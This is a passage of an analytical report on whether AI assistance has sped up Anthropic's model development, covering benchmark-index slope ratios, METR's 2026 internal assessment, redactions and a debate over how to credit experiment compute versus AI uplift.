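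That assumption could be wrong. Gains from a new training method often shrink as researchers use up the easy improvements, so without AI assistance progress might have slowed to 11 points a year. AI assistance would then be adding 3 points a year even though the trend stayed straight. Anthropic believes something like this has happened. In September 2026 it repeated its judgement that internal use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. A test for breaks in the trend can't detect this kind of contribution, because it compares current progress with past progress, not with what current progress would be without AI assistance.

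### Claude Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic introduced a measure of acceleration based on the AECI. The index combines results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to place model ability and test difficulty on one scale, so analysts can compare models that took different tests.

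Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new high for the company. It fitted a two-piece line to them and divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. It did this once for each of the three models before Mythos Preview, placing the breakpoint at that model, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

The wide range comes mostly from the short time after the later breakpoints. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so even a modest gain produces a very steep slope. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score two months later, the slope after Opus 4.6 would have been about half as large.

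A model's distance from the old trend depends less on the choice of breakpoint than the change in slope does. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted one line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, was about 1.0 point above the line, within the normal error.

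Scores near the top of the index are also less certain than those lower down. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. The ratio stayed relatively stable when Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, but Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

### Rival explanations for the jump

Todd considered an unusually large training run as one possible explanation. Such a run would raise Mythos Preview above the trend line once, and later models would stay above it only if Anthropic kept training at the larger scale. Opus 4.7's position supports this explanation, because a faster research process should have helped both models. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took this as confirmation that Mythos was above trend because of its size.

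Anthropic's internal benchmarks may also have made the model look more capable than it was. Outsiders converted its AECI score to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161, which was on the trend for the whole field. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while top scores on Epoch AI's index depend more on mathematics. However, the conversion started from Anthropic's own scores, so it is not an independent test.

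A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Epoch AI's table lists Opus 4.5 at 149.9 in November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. Closing that gap of about 4 points would account for most of the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's own trend, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. It would also explain how Mythos Preview could be far above Anthropic's trend but close to the trend for the field. A laboratory can make such a gain by copying its rivals' methods, but only until it has caught up.

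AI assistance could still explain the jump. Todd doubted it because research would have had to go about three times as fast, far more than seemed plausible with the tools available while Anthropic was building the model. Todd thought a larger training run, a catch-up or a fluke was more likely, but ruled nothing out.

If AI assistance had started a feedback loop, each model generation should have risen further above the earlier trend line than the one before. Anthropic's system cards for the next models allow a rough test of this.

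| Model | Month (2026) | AECI when first reported (95% interval) | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 155.5 | On trend |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | Above |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | Above, by about as much as other recent Mythos models |

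In June Anthropic concluded that the old trend had shifted upward, which was inconsistent with compounding acceleration. This conclusion was premature, because if the slope had doubled in April, Mythos 5 would have been only about 2.3 points higher after two months than with a one-time jump, well within its error of about 4 points. By September the difference would have grown to 5.7 points, so Mythos 5.1 is better evidence that the jump happened only once, although its interval is almost 11 points wide. METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled is evidence against a one-time jump.

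Anthropic also recalculates the whole index whenever it adds a model, which changes the scores of older models. Mythos 5's score fell from 161.3 in June to 159.5 in September, a revision equal to about seven weeks of progress on the old trend. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used only 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. Scores from different system cards therefore cannot reliably be combined into a single trend.

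Opus 5 makes it harder to explain the change in slope by model size alone. It was the first Opus model above the old trend, and it matched Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had introduced the Mythos models as a more capable class. Better methods probably contributed, whether people or AI systems found them. In July Anthropic did not see Opus 5 as a sign of further acceleration, but it called the evidence inconclusive.

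### Anthropic's grounds for crediting its researchers

Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview system card that the slope alone was not enough to identify its cause. The company gave four reasons for concluding that AI assistance had not doubled the pace of progress.

The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances Anthropic could identify. The company confirmed that they had made these advances without significant help from the models of the time. It gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the advances secret, so the public can't judge how much of the jump they explain. Interviews are also better for establishing who had an important idea than for measuring small time savings. If AI tools let a team test 20 ideas in the time it once took to test 15, the researcher with the successful idea could still truthfully say that a person had thought of it.

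Anthropic also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. The contributions were real but smaller than staff first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had checked only the positive claims, which could bias the result. Its third argument was that the uplift staff reported was far too small to double overall progress, according to the estimate described earlier.

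Both arguments are about what Mythos Preview did once it existed, so neither helps explain why its own score was so high. Only the interviews address that question directly.

The remaining argument was that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Anthropic concluded that even if AI had caused the change in slope, "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing". Mythos Preview's own contribution could appear only in the scores of later models.

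Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that this reasoning "seems backward", because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a more capable one should produce an even larger one. The timing argument is correct about which model was responsible, but if AI caused the change, it is a reason to expect faster progress from Mythos Preview onward. Greenblatt considered this a minor or moderate flaw in the assessment. It matters only if AI caused much of the jump, which the interviews suggest it did not.

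### How large a change eight models could reveal

A simple calculation gives the smallest change in slope that an analyst could reliably detect with eight models released three months apart, if the trend before the break is 13.6 points a year. The calculation assumes that the analyst knows the date of the break in advance, that the two pieces of the line meet there, and that each model's distance from the line is random and independent of the others.

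The typical size of those distances, the scatter, can be estimated from public data. Epoch AI's table contains eight record-setting Anthropic models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, on average three months apart. A straight line through their scores rises by 13.1 points a year, close to Anthropic's own figure, and the scatter around it is about 1.2 points. The uncertainty that follows is:

standard error of the change in slope = scatter ÷ (spacing in years × √*Q*)

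*Q* depends on the number of models and the position of the break. For eight models with the break halfway, it is 2.5, so the standard error is 1.2 ÷ (0.25 × 1.58), or about 3 points a year. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the true change must be about 3.5 standard errors, because eight models give only a rough estimate of the scatter. That is about 11 points a year, which would raise the slope from 13.6 to about 24.

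The last column of the table shows the same calculation with a scatter of 2 points, which is closer to the error in the scores of recent models.

| Models after the break | Smallest detectable change (points a year) | Slope ratio | Slope ratio if the scatter is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 13 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 22 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

With a scatter of 1.2 points, an analyst could detect a doubling of the pace about six months after the break, once two models had come out. Four models would not be enough if the scatter were 2 points. An analyst who also had to search for the date of the break would need a larger change.

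A single new model can show that something has changed, but it can't distinguish a single jump from a steeper slope. Under the same assumptions, if nothing has changed, a ninth model two months after the eighth should fall within about 3.6 points of the old line 95 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, clearly outside that range. With a scatter of 2, the range widens to about 6 points, which would include it.

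Detecting smaller effects requires much longer records. A 30 per cent speed-up would take about fourteen models to detect, seven on each side of the break. Those releases would span more than three years, during which compute and staff would also keep growing. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for researcher uplift implies that overall progress is only 18 per cent faster. That would add about 2.5 points a year on the AECI, less than a quarter of the smallest change that could be reliably detected with eight models.

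## METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave the nonprofit METR access to internal data. METR wanted to establish whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Data on unreleased models gave METR more points on the trend, and records of compute and staff could help explain any change in it. No other study has come as close to separating the inputs, although outsiders can check only part of the result.

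### What METR could see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. The team also reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists employee surveys as another source.

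*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own, more detailed description of the data. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The data include measurements from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and from reinforcement learning, as well as the training compute used in each domain and forecasts of how a future model would perform. These records let METR test explanations that the public debate over Mythos Preview had left open.

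*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR could question the researchers who knew what the scores meant, but it could not check the scores by running its own tests.

METR dated models by the day most Anthropic employees gained access, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline. Public release dates can hide an acceleration if the company holds newer models back longer. Suppose two models score 10 points apart and reach employees six months apart, a pace of 20 points a year. If the company releases the older model after one month and the newer one after three, their release dates are eight months apart, a pace of 15 points a year. Employee access is also roughly when a model can start to help build its successors,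 so the same dates are useful for studying AI assistance.

### How much the pace changed

METR compared the growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the earlier period came after the 2024 acceleration, so METR was not simply counting that acceleration again.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
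|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

According to Mowshowitz, the system card for a recent Haiku model gave an estimate of about 1.7, and adding newer, unreleased internal models raised it to about 1.9. With public models alone, an analyst could still argue that Anthropic's scores had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then kept rising at the old rate. The internal models were further above the old trend, which made a lasting change in slope more plausible.

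The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. The results changed most with the assumption about how hard the tasks are. For example, suppose a company's models solve 60 per cent of a new benchmark one year and 90 per cent the next, and the tasks are evenly spread in difficulty. The models have then crossed 30 per cent of the benchmark's difficulty range, which is a gain of 12 points if the range is 40 points wide on the index and 24 points if it is 80 points wide. If the company used to gain 12 points a year, the narrower range implies that its rate of progress hasn't changed, while the wider range implies that the rate has doubled.

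Results on other benchmarks limit the range, but few tasks are hard enough to distinguish the newest models, so the top of the scale remains loosely constrained. Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration.

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. An error around October 2025 has a large effect because it changes the slopes both before and after that date. On Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 points a year, its models would have gained about 21.5 points between March 2024 and October 2025. At 1.9 times that rate, they would have gained about 26 points in the following year. If the scores around October 2025 were 4 points too low, correcting them would add 4 points to the earlier gain and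 subtract 4 from the later one, which would reduce the ratio of the two slopes from 1.9 to about 1.4. A single recent score can be wrong by that much, but several models would have to share the error to move the whole line.

The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' high scores would then overstate what their models can do, and including them would make the comparison worse, so 1.9 would be the better estimate. METR also considered that Anthropic may have been slow before late 2025, in which case even an accurate ratio would exaggerate how unusual the present pace is.

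METR's judgement that the pace had about doubled therefore depends on more than the index. Most, but not all, of the team reached it after also considering evidence that Anthropic redacted. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caveat that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. This matters for forecasts because choosing a research direction is messy work, and AI would have to improve at it before it could take over most of a researcher's job.

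### From acceleration to AI's share

Training compute was the easiest alternative cause to check. In Anthropic's 81-fold example, training compute would have to grow 27-fold a year to double the pace of progress by itself, and METR could hardly have missed growth that large in the records. An outsider would find it harder to rule out compute as the cause of a smaller acceleration. If training compute grew 5.8-fold a year instead of the usual threefold, progress would be 1.3 times as fast, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025.

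METR had figures for training compute, and Chan and Huamani report that it "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration. Experiment compute could still be a cause, and Tadepalli argues that it explains much of the acceleration.

METR was less sure about the remaining causes. It judged that factors other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025. This agrees with Anthropic's own view of the 2025 speed-up, and with the company's finding that Claude led less than 1 per cent of its research work as late as February 2026. For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this figure subjective and substantially uncertain.

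If the faster pace has been roughly constant since October 2025, these judgements imply that the other factors faded as AI's contribution grew. Suppose a laboratory's pace rises from 10 to 20 points a year, and AI at first supplies 3 of the 10 extra points. If AI supplies 8 of them a year later, everything else now supplies 2 instead of 7. This could happen if the gains from a new training method were shrinking. Cotra's reading of the assessment is similar, in that a mix of causes started the acceleration and AI now mostly sustains it. But the scores would be the same if AI still supplied 3 points and the other factors 7, so showing that AI's share has grown requires other evidence.

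The 80 per cent figure also describes a single moment. If AI's share rose steadily from 30 to 80 per cent over the year, it averaged 55 per cent, and applying METR's figure to all the progress since October 2025 would overstate AI's contribution.

If AI assistance accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. Without AI's 8 points, the laboratory in this example would gain 12 a year instead of 20, and 20/12 is about 1.7. The next table gives the same calculation for other values.

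| Acceleration | AI's effect if its share is 50% | If 80% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

METR's central figures therefore fall short of a doubling relative to progress without AI, one of the baselines in Anthropic's safety threshold, though the uncertainty extends well past a doubling. The calculation also assumes that progress without AI would have been at least as fast as before. If it would have slowed, AI could account for more than 100 per cent of the acceleration.

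Greenblatt's formula converts an effect of 1.7 into a researcher uplift of about 3.5. This assumes experiment compute stayed on trend and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. Staff reported a far larger speed-up, 12-fold, in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

### Hiring and the views of Anthropic's staff

One researcher METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. By Greenblatt's formula, for hiring to supply half of a doubling, Anthropic would need about 2.8 times as many researchers as on its earlier trend, and more if their work overlapped. Ordinary staff growth does not count, because the earlier rate of progress already includes its effect.

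METR reviewed headcount data, and its 80 per cent estimate leaves a fifth of the acceleration for hiring and all other causes combined. Hiring alone could account for that fifth if Anthropic had about 1.6 times as many researchers as its earlier trend would have given it. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with a large increase in hiring, but not with hiring as the main cause of the acceleration.

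The researcher could still be right about part of the company. A team that has just gained several strong researchers may improve mainly because of them, while a team whose staff has not changed may owe its gains to coding agents. Headcount also does not measure the quality of new hires, so it would understate what hiring contributed if Anthropic hired people with unusually valuable ideas or knowledge of rivals' methods.

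Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI assistance they now tried far more ideas. This makes it more credible that AI affects research, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Researchers who could run only a few experiments presumably chose the most promising ones, so the added experiments are probably worth less on average than those they would have run anyway.

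Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, according to Brinsa. They know the research better than anyone, but each of them works on only part of it. METR's figure of 80 per cent is therefore the judgement of outsiders who weighed conflicting accounts.

METR also found that AI working fully autonomously could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of AI's contribution so far therefore comes from making people more productive. Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If labour and compute were strong complements, a shortage of experiment compute should eventually become one. METR's finding is some evidence that this had not happened by October, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the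 finding.

### The review of the August risk report

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research in a May review of the company's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish this (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked a substantial acceleration of AI research before full automation. Testing only whether AI can replace researchers would miss this acceleration, which METR went on to study in the autumn.

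Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addressed acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebases. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR could compare this with a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration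 overall.

The public statement was accurate if the true value was 1.97, but it was also consistent with much smaller values. If the factor refers to overall progress, Greenblatt's formula gives a researcher uplift of about 2 for an acceleration of 1.3, and about 5 for an acceleration of 1.97. A reader of the public report could not tell which was closer to Anthropic's estimate. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also much smaller than the uncertainty in every measure of acceleration, so a yes-or-no answer about whether the company had passed 2 conveyed little.

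The indicator calls for some caution because it was one of several, METR derived the figure from Anthropic's data, and an acceleration relative to the past can include the effects of hiring and compute as well as AI. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but the two disagreed about how close the company already was to its early-warning threshold.

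### The redactions and what readers must take on trust

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says the terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot examine.

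According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because an analyst could use them to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, without relying on the benchmark index or on Greenblatt's assumption that better methods account for two thirds of progress. They still would not show whether people or AI had improved the methods. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, notes that the report's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI were also redacted.

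Readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain what it meant. Another competent team with the same data might have put AI's share at 50 or 95 per cent. The redaction table and assurances about METR's independence cannot narrow that range.

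Readers have some reasons to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect their prior hopes or assumptions. The earlier review also shows that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic in public.

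METR also disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. During the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that singled out METR as a suitable outside evaluator, so METR stood to lose a possible future role.

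Partway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Verified figures on Anthropic's compute use would also have helped to measure AI's contribution, though that was not the check's purpose.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, said on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He was less specific than METR about how much AI speeds up research, saying, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say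 exactly how much."

The argument is strong for details of training methods, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for totals, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, though competitors could learn even from a total how much a line of research is worth. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Anthropic's plan to admit evaluators from several organisations would partly remedy this, because a second team could interpret the same evidence without Anthropic having to publish it.

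## When AI assistance leads a laboratory to use more compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's acceleration and credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of it. Experiment compute is harder to account for because AI assistance may increase it by giving faster researchers more experiments to run. Here, the "compute response" means the extra experiment compute that a laboratory uses for this reason. Crediting its benefits to compute instead of AI can cut AI's share almost in half.

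### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of AI assistance is what it adds to progress if experiment compute stays where it would have been without AI. The total effect also includes the gains from the extra compute that the laboratory uses because of AI assistance. Medical researchers make the same distinction. For example, a drug for joint pain may help patients lose weight partly because they start to exercise. The drug's total effect on weight includes the loss due to exercise, but its direct effect does not.

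The next table applies the formula Greenblatt published at Redwood Research to a laboratory with a researcher uplift of 2.5. It covers the case where the laboratory raises its experiment compute by the same factor and the case where it doesn't. Training compute stays on trend in both cases.

| Researcher uplift | Experiment compute relative to trend | Research pace | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
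| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1.66 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The direct effect makes overall progress 1.4 times as fast, and the total effect makes it twice as fast. Uplift and extra chips together add more than the sum of what each would add alone, because faster researchers get more out of each chip.

### Tadepalli's argument

In November 2026 Tadepalli argued that METR's 80 per cent includes a large contribution from experiment compute. METR ruled out unusual growth in training compute, but a laboratory can expand its final training runs at the usual rate while running many more smaller tests. METR's description of the data it received, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists training compute in each domain but does not mention experiment compute.

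METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to assign more chips to experiments when it needs them. If that is right, Anthropic could have done the same over the past year.

Statements from Anthropic's staff suggest that AI assistance led the company to use more compute. Barlark reports that one researcher described people trying ten ideas at once to see which worked, and that another credited Claude with letting them run many more experiments in parallel. A third was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". More experiments usually need more chips, although staff could have run smaller experiments. None of these remarks gives the amount of compute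 involved.

Tadepalli then asks how much compute a well-run laboratory would add. In Greenblatt's formula, the value of one more unit of experiment compute depends on how much labour there is to use it:

value of an extra unit of compute ∝ (uplift ÷ experiment compute)^0.55

Suppose a laboratory used to add chips until the last one was just worth its cost. An uplift of 2.5 makes the next chip worth 1.66 times as much, so the laboratory should add more. The value of another chip falls back to its old level only when experiment compute has also risen 2.5-fold. If chips cost the same and a given amount of progress is worth the same as before, experiment compute should rise by the same factor as uplift.

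Taking the logarithm of the formula turns the product into a sum, which gives each input a separate contribution:

log(research pace) = 0.55 × log(uplift) + 0.45 × log(experiment compute)

If both inputs rise by the same factor, uplift accounts for 55 per cent of the total and compute for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to experiment compute. The remaining 20 per cent still comes from other causes, such as hiring.

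The calculation assumes that METR counted the compute response as part of AI's contribution. If METR instead counted it among the other causes, Tadepalli would be subtracting it twice. Outsiders can't check which METR did, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 per cent figure.

If experiment compute keeps up with uplift, researchers are also getting much less help than the roughly tenfold uplift that Cotra inferred by assuming that compute stayed on trend. A research pace of 2.5 then takes an uplift of only 2.5 at the start, and about 3.5 after six months of ideas getting harder to find. The 12-fold speed-up that staff reported in informal polls fits Cotra's version far better, because a 12-fold uplift with matching compute would raise research effort 12-fold, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress. The polls are weak evidence, but anyone who accepts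 them has to doubt that compute fully kept up.

### How strongly compute responds

METR's 80 per cent could be a direct effect if experiment compute accounted for no more than the other 20 per cent. Under the formula, this means experiment compute grew at most 31 per cent as much as uplift on a logarithmic scale. With an uplift of 4, experiment compute would then be at most about 1.5 times its trend level, instead of 4 times. Tadepalli considers several reasons why compute might have responded this weakly to uplift.

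One limit is that compute gets more expensive as a laboratory uses more of it. The laboratory may be able to use idle chips first, but after that it has to outbid other buyers, shrink its training runs or turn away customers. The table shows how rising costs would weaken the response, using the same formula and the same rule for when to stop adding chips.

| Rise in marginal cost each time experiment compute doubles | Experiment compute at an uplift of 4 | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
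|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8 | 62% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 1.6 | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 1.5 | 81% | 64% |

The last column uses Tadepalli's assumption that METR's 80 per cent includes both uplift and the compute response. Barlark reports Tadepalli's own result as a cost that rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling before AI's share reaches 80 per cent, which matches the bottom row.

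Costs probably do not rise that steeply for a single laboratory. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute is probably outside the frontier laboratories, so one of them can bid for chips that others now use. But even a much gentler rise undermines Tadepalli's headline claim that AI's share is below 50 per cent, because an increase of 15 per cent per doubling is enough to raise the share to 50. Anthropic was already paying well above its long-term prices for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Tadepalli therefore has a good case against reading 80 per cent as a direct effect, but a weak case for putting the direct effect below half.

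The response could also be weak because Anthropic was slow to move its chips. But according to Barlark, Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier laboratories did not reconsider their compute allocation every month. METR's figure could be a direct effect only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which would be poor management if the chips were available.

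Spending figures suggest they may not have been. Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate it would have spent about $7.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but You reports nearly $10 billion, about a third more. Higher prices accounted for some of the excess, so Anthropic's total compute was probably no more than 1.3 times its trend.

If a laboratory responded fully to an uplift of 2.5, its experiment compute would be 2.5 times its trend, and the share of its chips devoted to experiments would have had to nearly double. A laboratory that started with a quarter of its chips on experiments could manage this, but one that started with 45 per cent would have only about 15 per cent left for final training runs and customers together. Anthropic has not published its starting share. A partial response seems more likely than a full one. If the share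 did not change at all, AI would account for about 85 per cent of the joint gain.

AI would also account for more of the acceleration if the labour exponent were far above 0.55. With an exponent of 0.9, AI would account for 72 per cent of the acceleration even with a full compute response. Tadepalli finds such a high exponent implausible because a laboratory that spends efficiently divides its budget between inputs in proportion to their exponents. At 0.9, it would spend nine times as much on staff as on research compute, but in the Epoch AI estimates that Tadepalli cites, staff cost less than compute.

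Greenblatt's more moderate range of exponents, 0.3 to 0.7, still puts AI's share between 24 and 56 per cent if compute responds fully. The share passes half at an exponent of 0.625, but OpenAI's budget for 2025 suggested a lower value of about 0.58.

The last objection concerns the formula itself. Labour and compute may be complements if researchers who try more ideas soon run short of compute, as the staff interviews suggest. This strengthens Tadepalli's case. If the price of chips does not depend on how many the laboratory uses, both inputs should still rise by the same factor, whatever the elasticity of substitution. Their relative importance and the 55 to 45 split then stay constant as they grow. Tadepalli can therefore say that the headline result does not depend on the specific equation.

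When chips get more expensive, complementarity leads the laboratory to buy more of them than the table suggests, because its researchers can do little without them. Suppose the marginal cost of compute quadruples with every doubling of compute, and uplift is 4. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, AI accounts for 85 per cent of the joint gain. With an elasticity of 0.5, its share is 64 per cent if the analyst counts uplift first and 80 per cent if the analyst counts compute first, for an average of 72 per cent. Barlark reports a similar limit from Tadepalli, under 75 per cent.

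### The case for crediting AI with the response

If labour and compute were perfect complements, neither uplift from AI nor extra compute would achieve anything without the other. The direct effect of AI would then be zero even if AI had started the whole acceleration, and few people would accept that AI had contributed nothing.

One can instead ask how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI assistance. Its researchers would have coded fewer experiments, and the company would have had less reason to give them chips. If the extra compute would not have gone to experiments without AI, then AI should get credit for the compute's contribution as well as its own. METR's 80 per cent may well be right for this question. According to Barlark, Tadepalli's charitable reading is that METR credited the extra compute to AI because that compute mattered only once AI had arrived.

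This convention covers only the compute that AI assistance caused the laboratory to use. Suppose experiment compute reaches 2.5 times its trend alongside an uplift of 2.5, but new funding alone would have raised compute to 1.5 times its trend. The part due to funding supplies about a fifth of the gain in research pace and counts as compute under either convention. AI's total effect is then 80 per cent of the joint gain, and its direct effect is 55 per cent.

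The total effect also depends on where the extra chips came from. If Anthropic took them from final training runs, those runs would have been larger without AI assistance, so the total effect is the gain from better methods minus the loss from smaller runs. Taking chips from customers does not immediately slow progress in this way, although the lost revenue may reduce what the company can buy later.

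Anthropic's safety threshold distinguishes automation from extra compute but does not specify how to treat compute that grew because of automation. Its baseline is progress without significant AI contributions, which suggests counting the total effect, including that added compute. At METR's central figures, the total effect makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, while a direct share of 44 per cent would make it about 1.3 times as fast.

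### Limits on compute and limits on automated research

Tadepalli concludes that if experiment compute plays a large role, this favours regulations that restrict it. Barlark connects this to a proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap both research and training compute. To predict the effect of such a cap, a regulator needs to know how fast research would go with AI assistance but fewer chips.

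The effect of capping experiment compute at its old trend depends on how credit for the doubled pace of progress is divided between AI assistance and compute. If the doubling came from an uplift of 2.5 with a full compute response, the cap would reduce overall progress from 2 times its former pace to 1.4 times. If it came from an uplift of 5.3 with no compute response, the cap would change nothing, because the laboratory would already be within it.

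The cause of the earlier acceleration matters much less for a stricter cap. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, halving experiment compute slows research by 27 per cent, whatever that cause was. If the inputs are complements, a cap could even slow research more where AI caused all of the acceleration. With an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory with an uplift of 5.3 and no extra compute would slow by 45 per cent if it had to halve its experiments, because compute would already be its scarcer input. A regulator should therefore care more about how easily AI labour can replace experiments in future than about compute's share of the 2026 acceleration.

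Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled a related case, slower compute growth, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, spending on compute also contributes to algorithmic progress, so slower compute growth means proportionally slower growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model assumes there can be no software-only singularity, in which better software keeps accelerating progress without more chips. Its support for compute limits therefore depends partly on excluding the case in which they would work least well.

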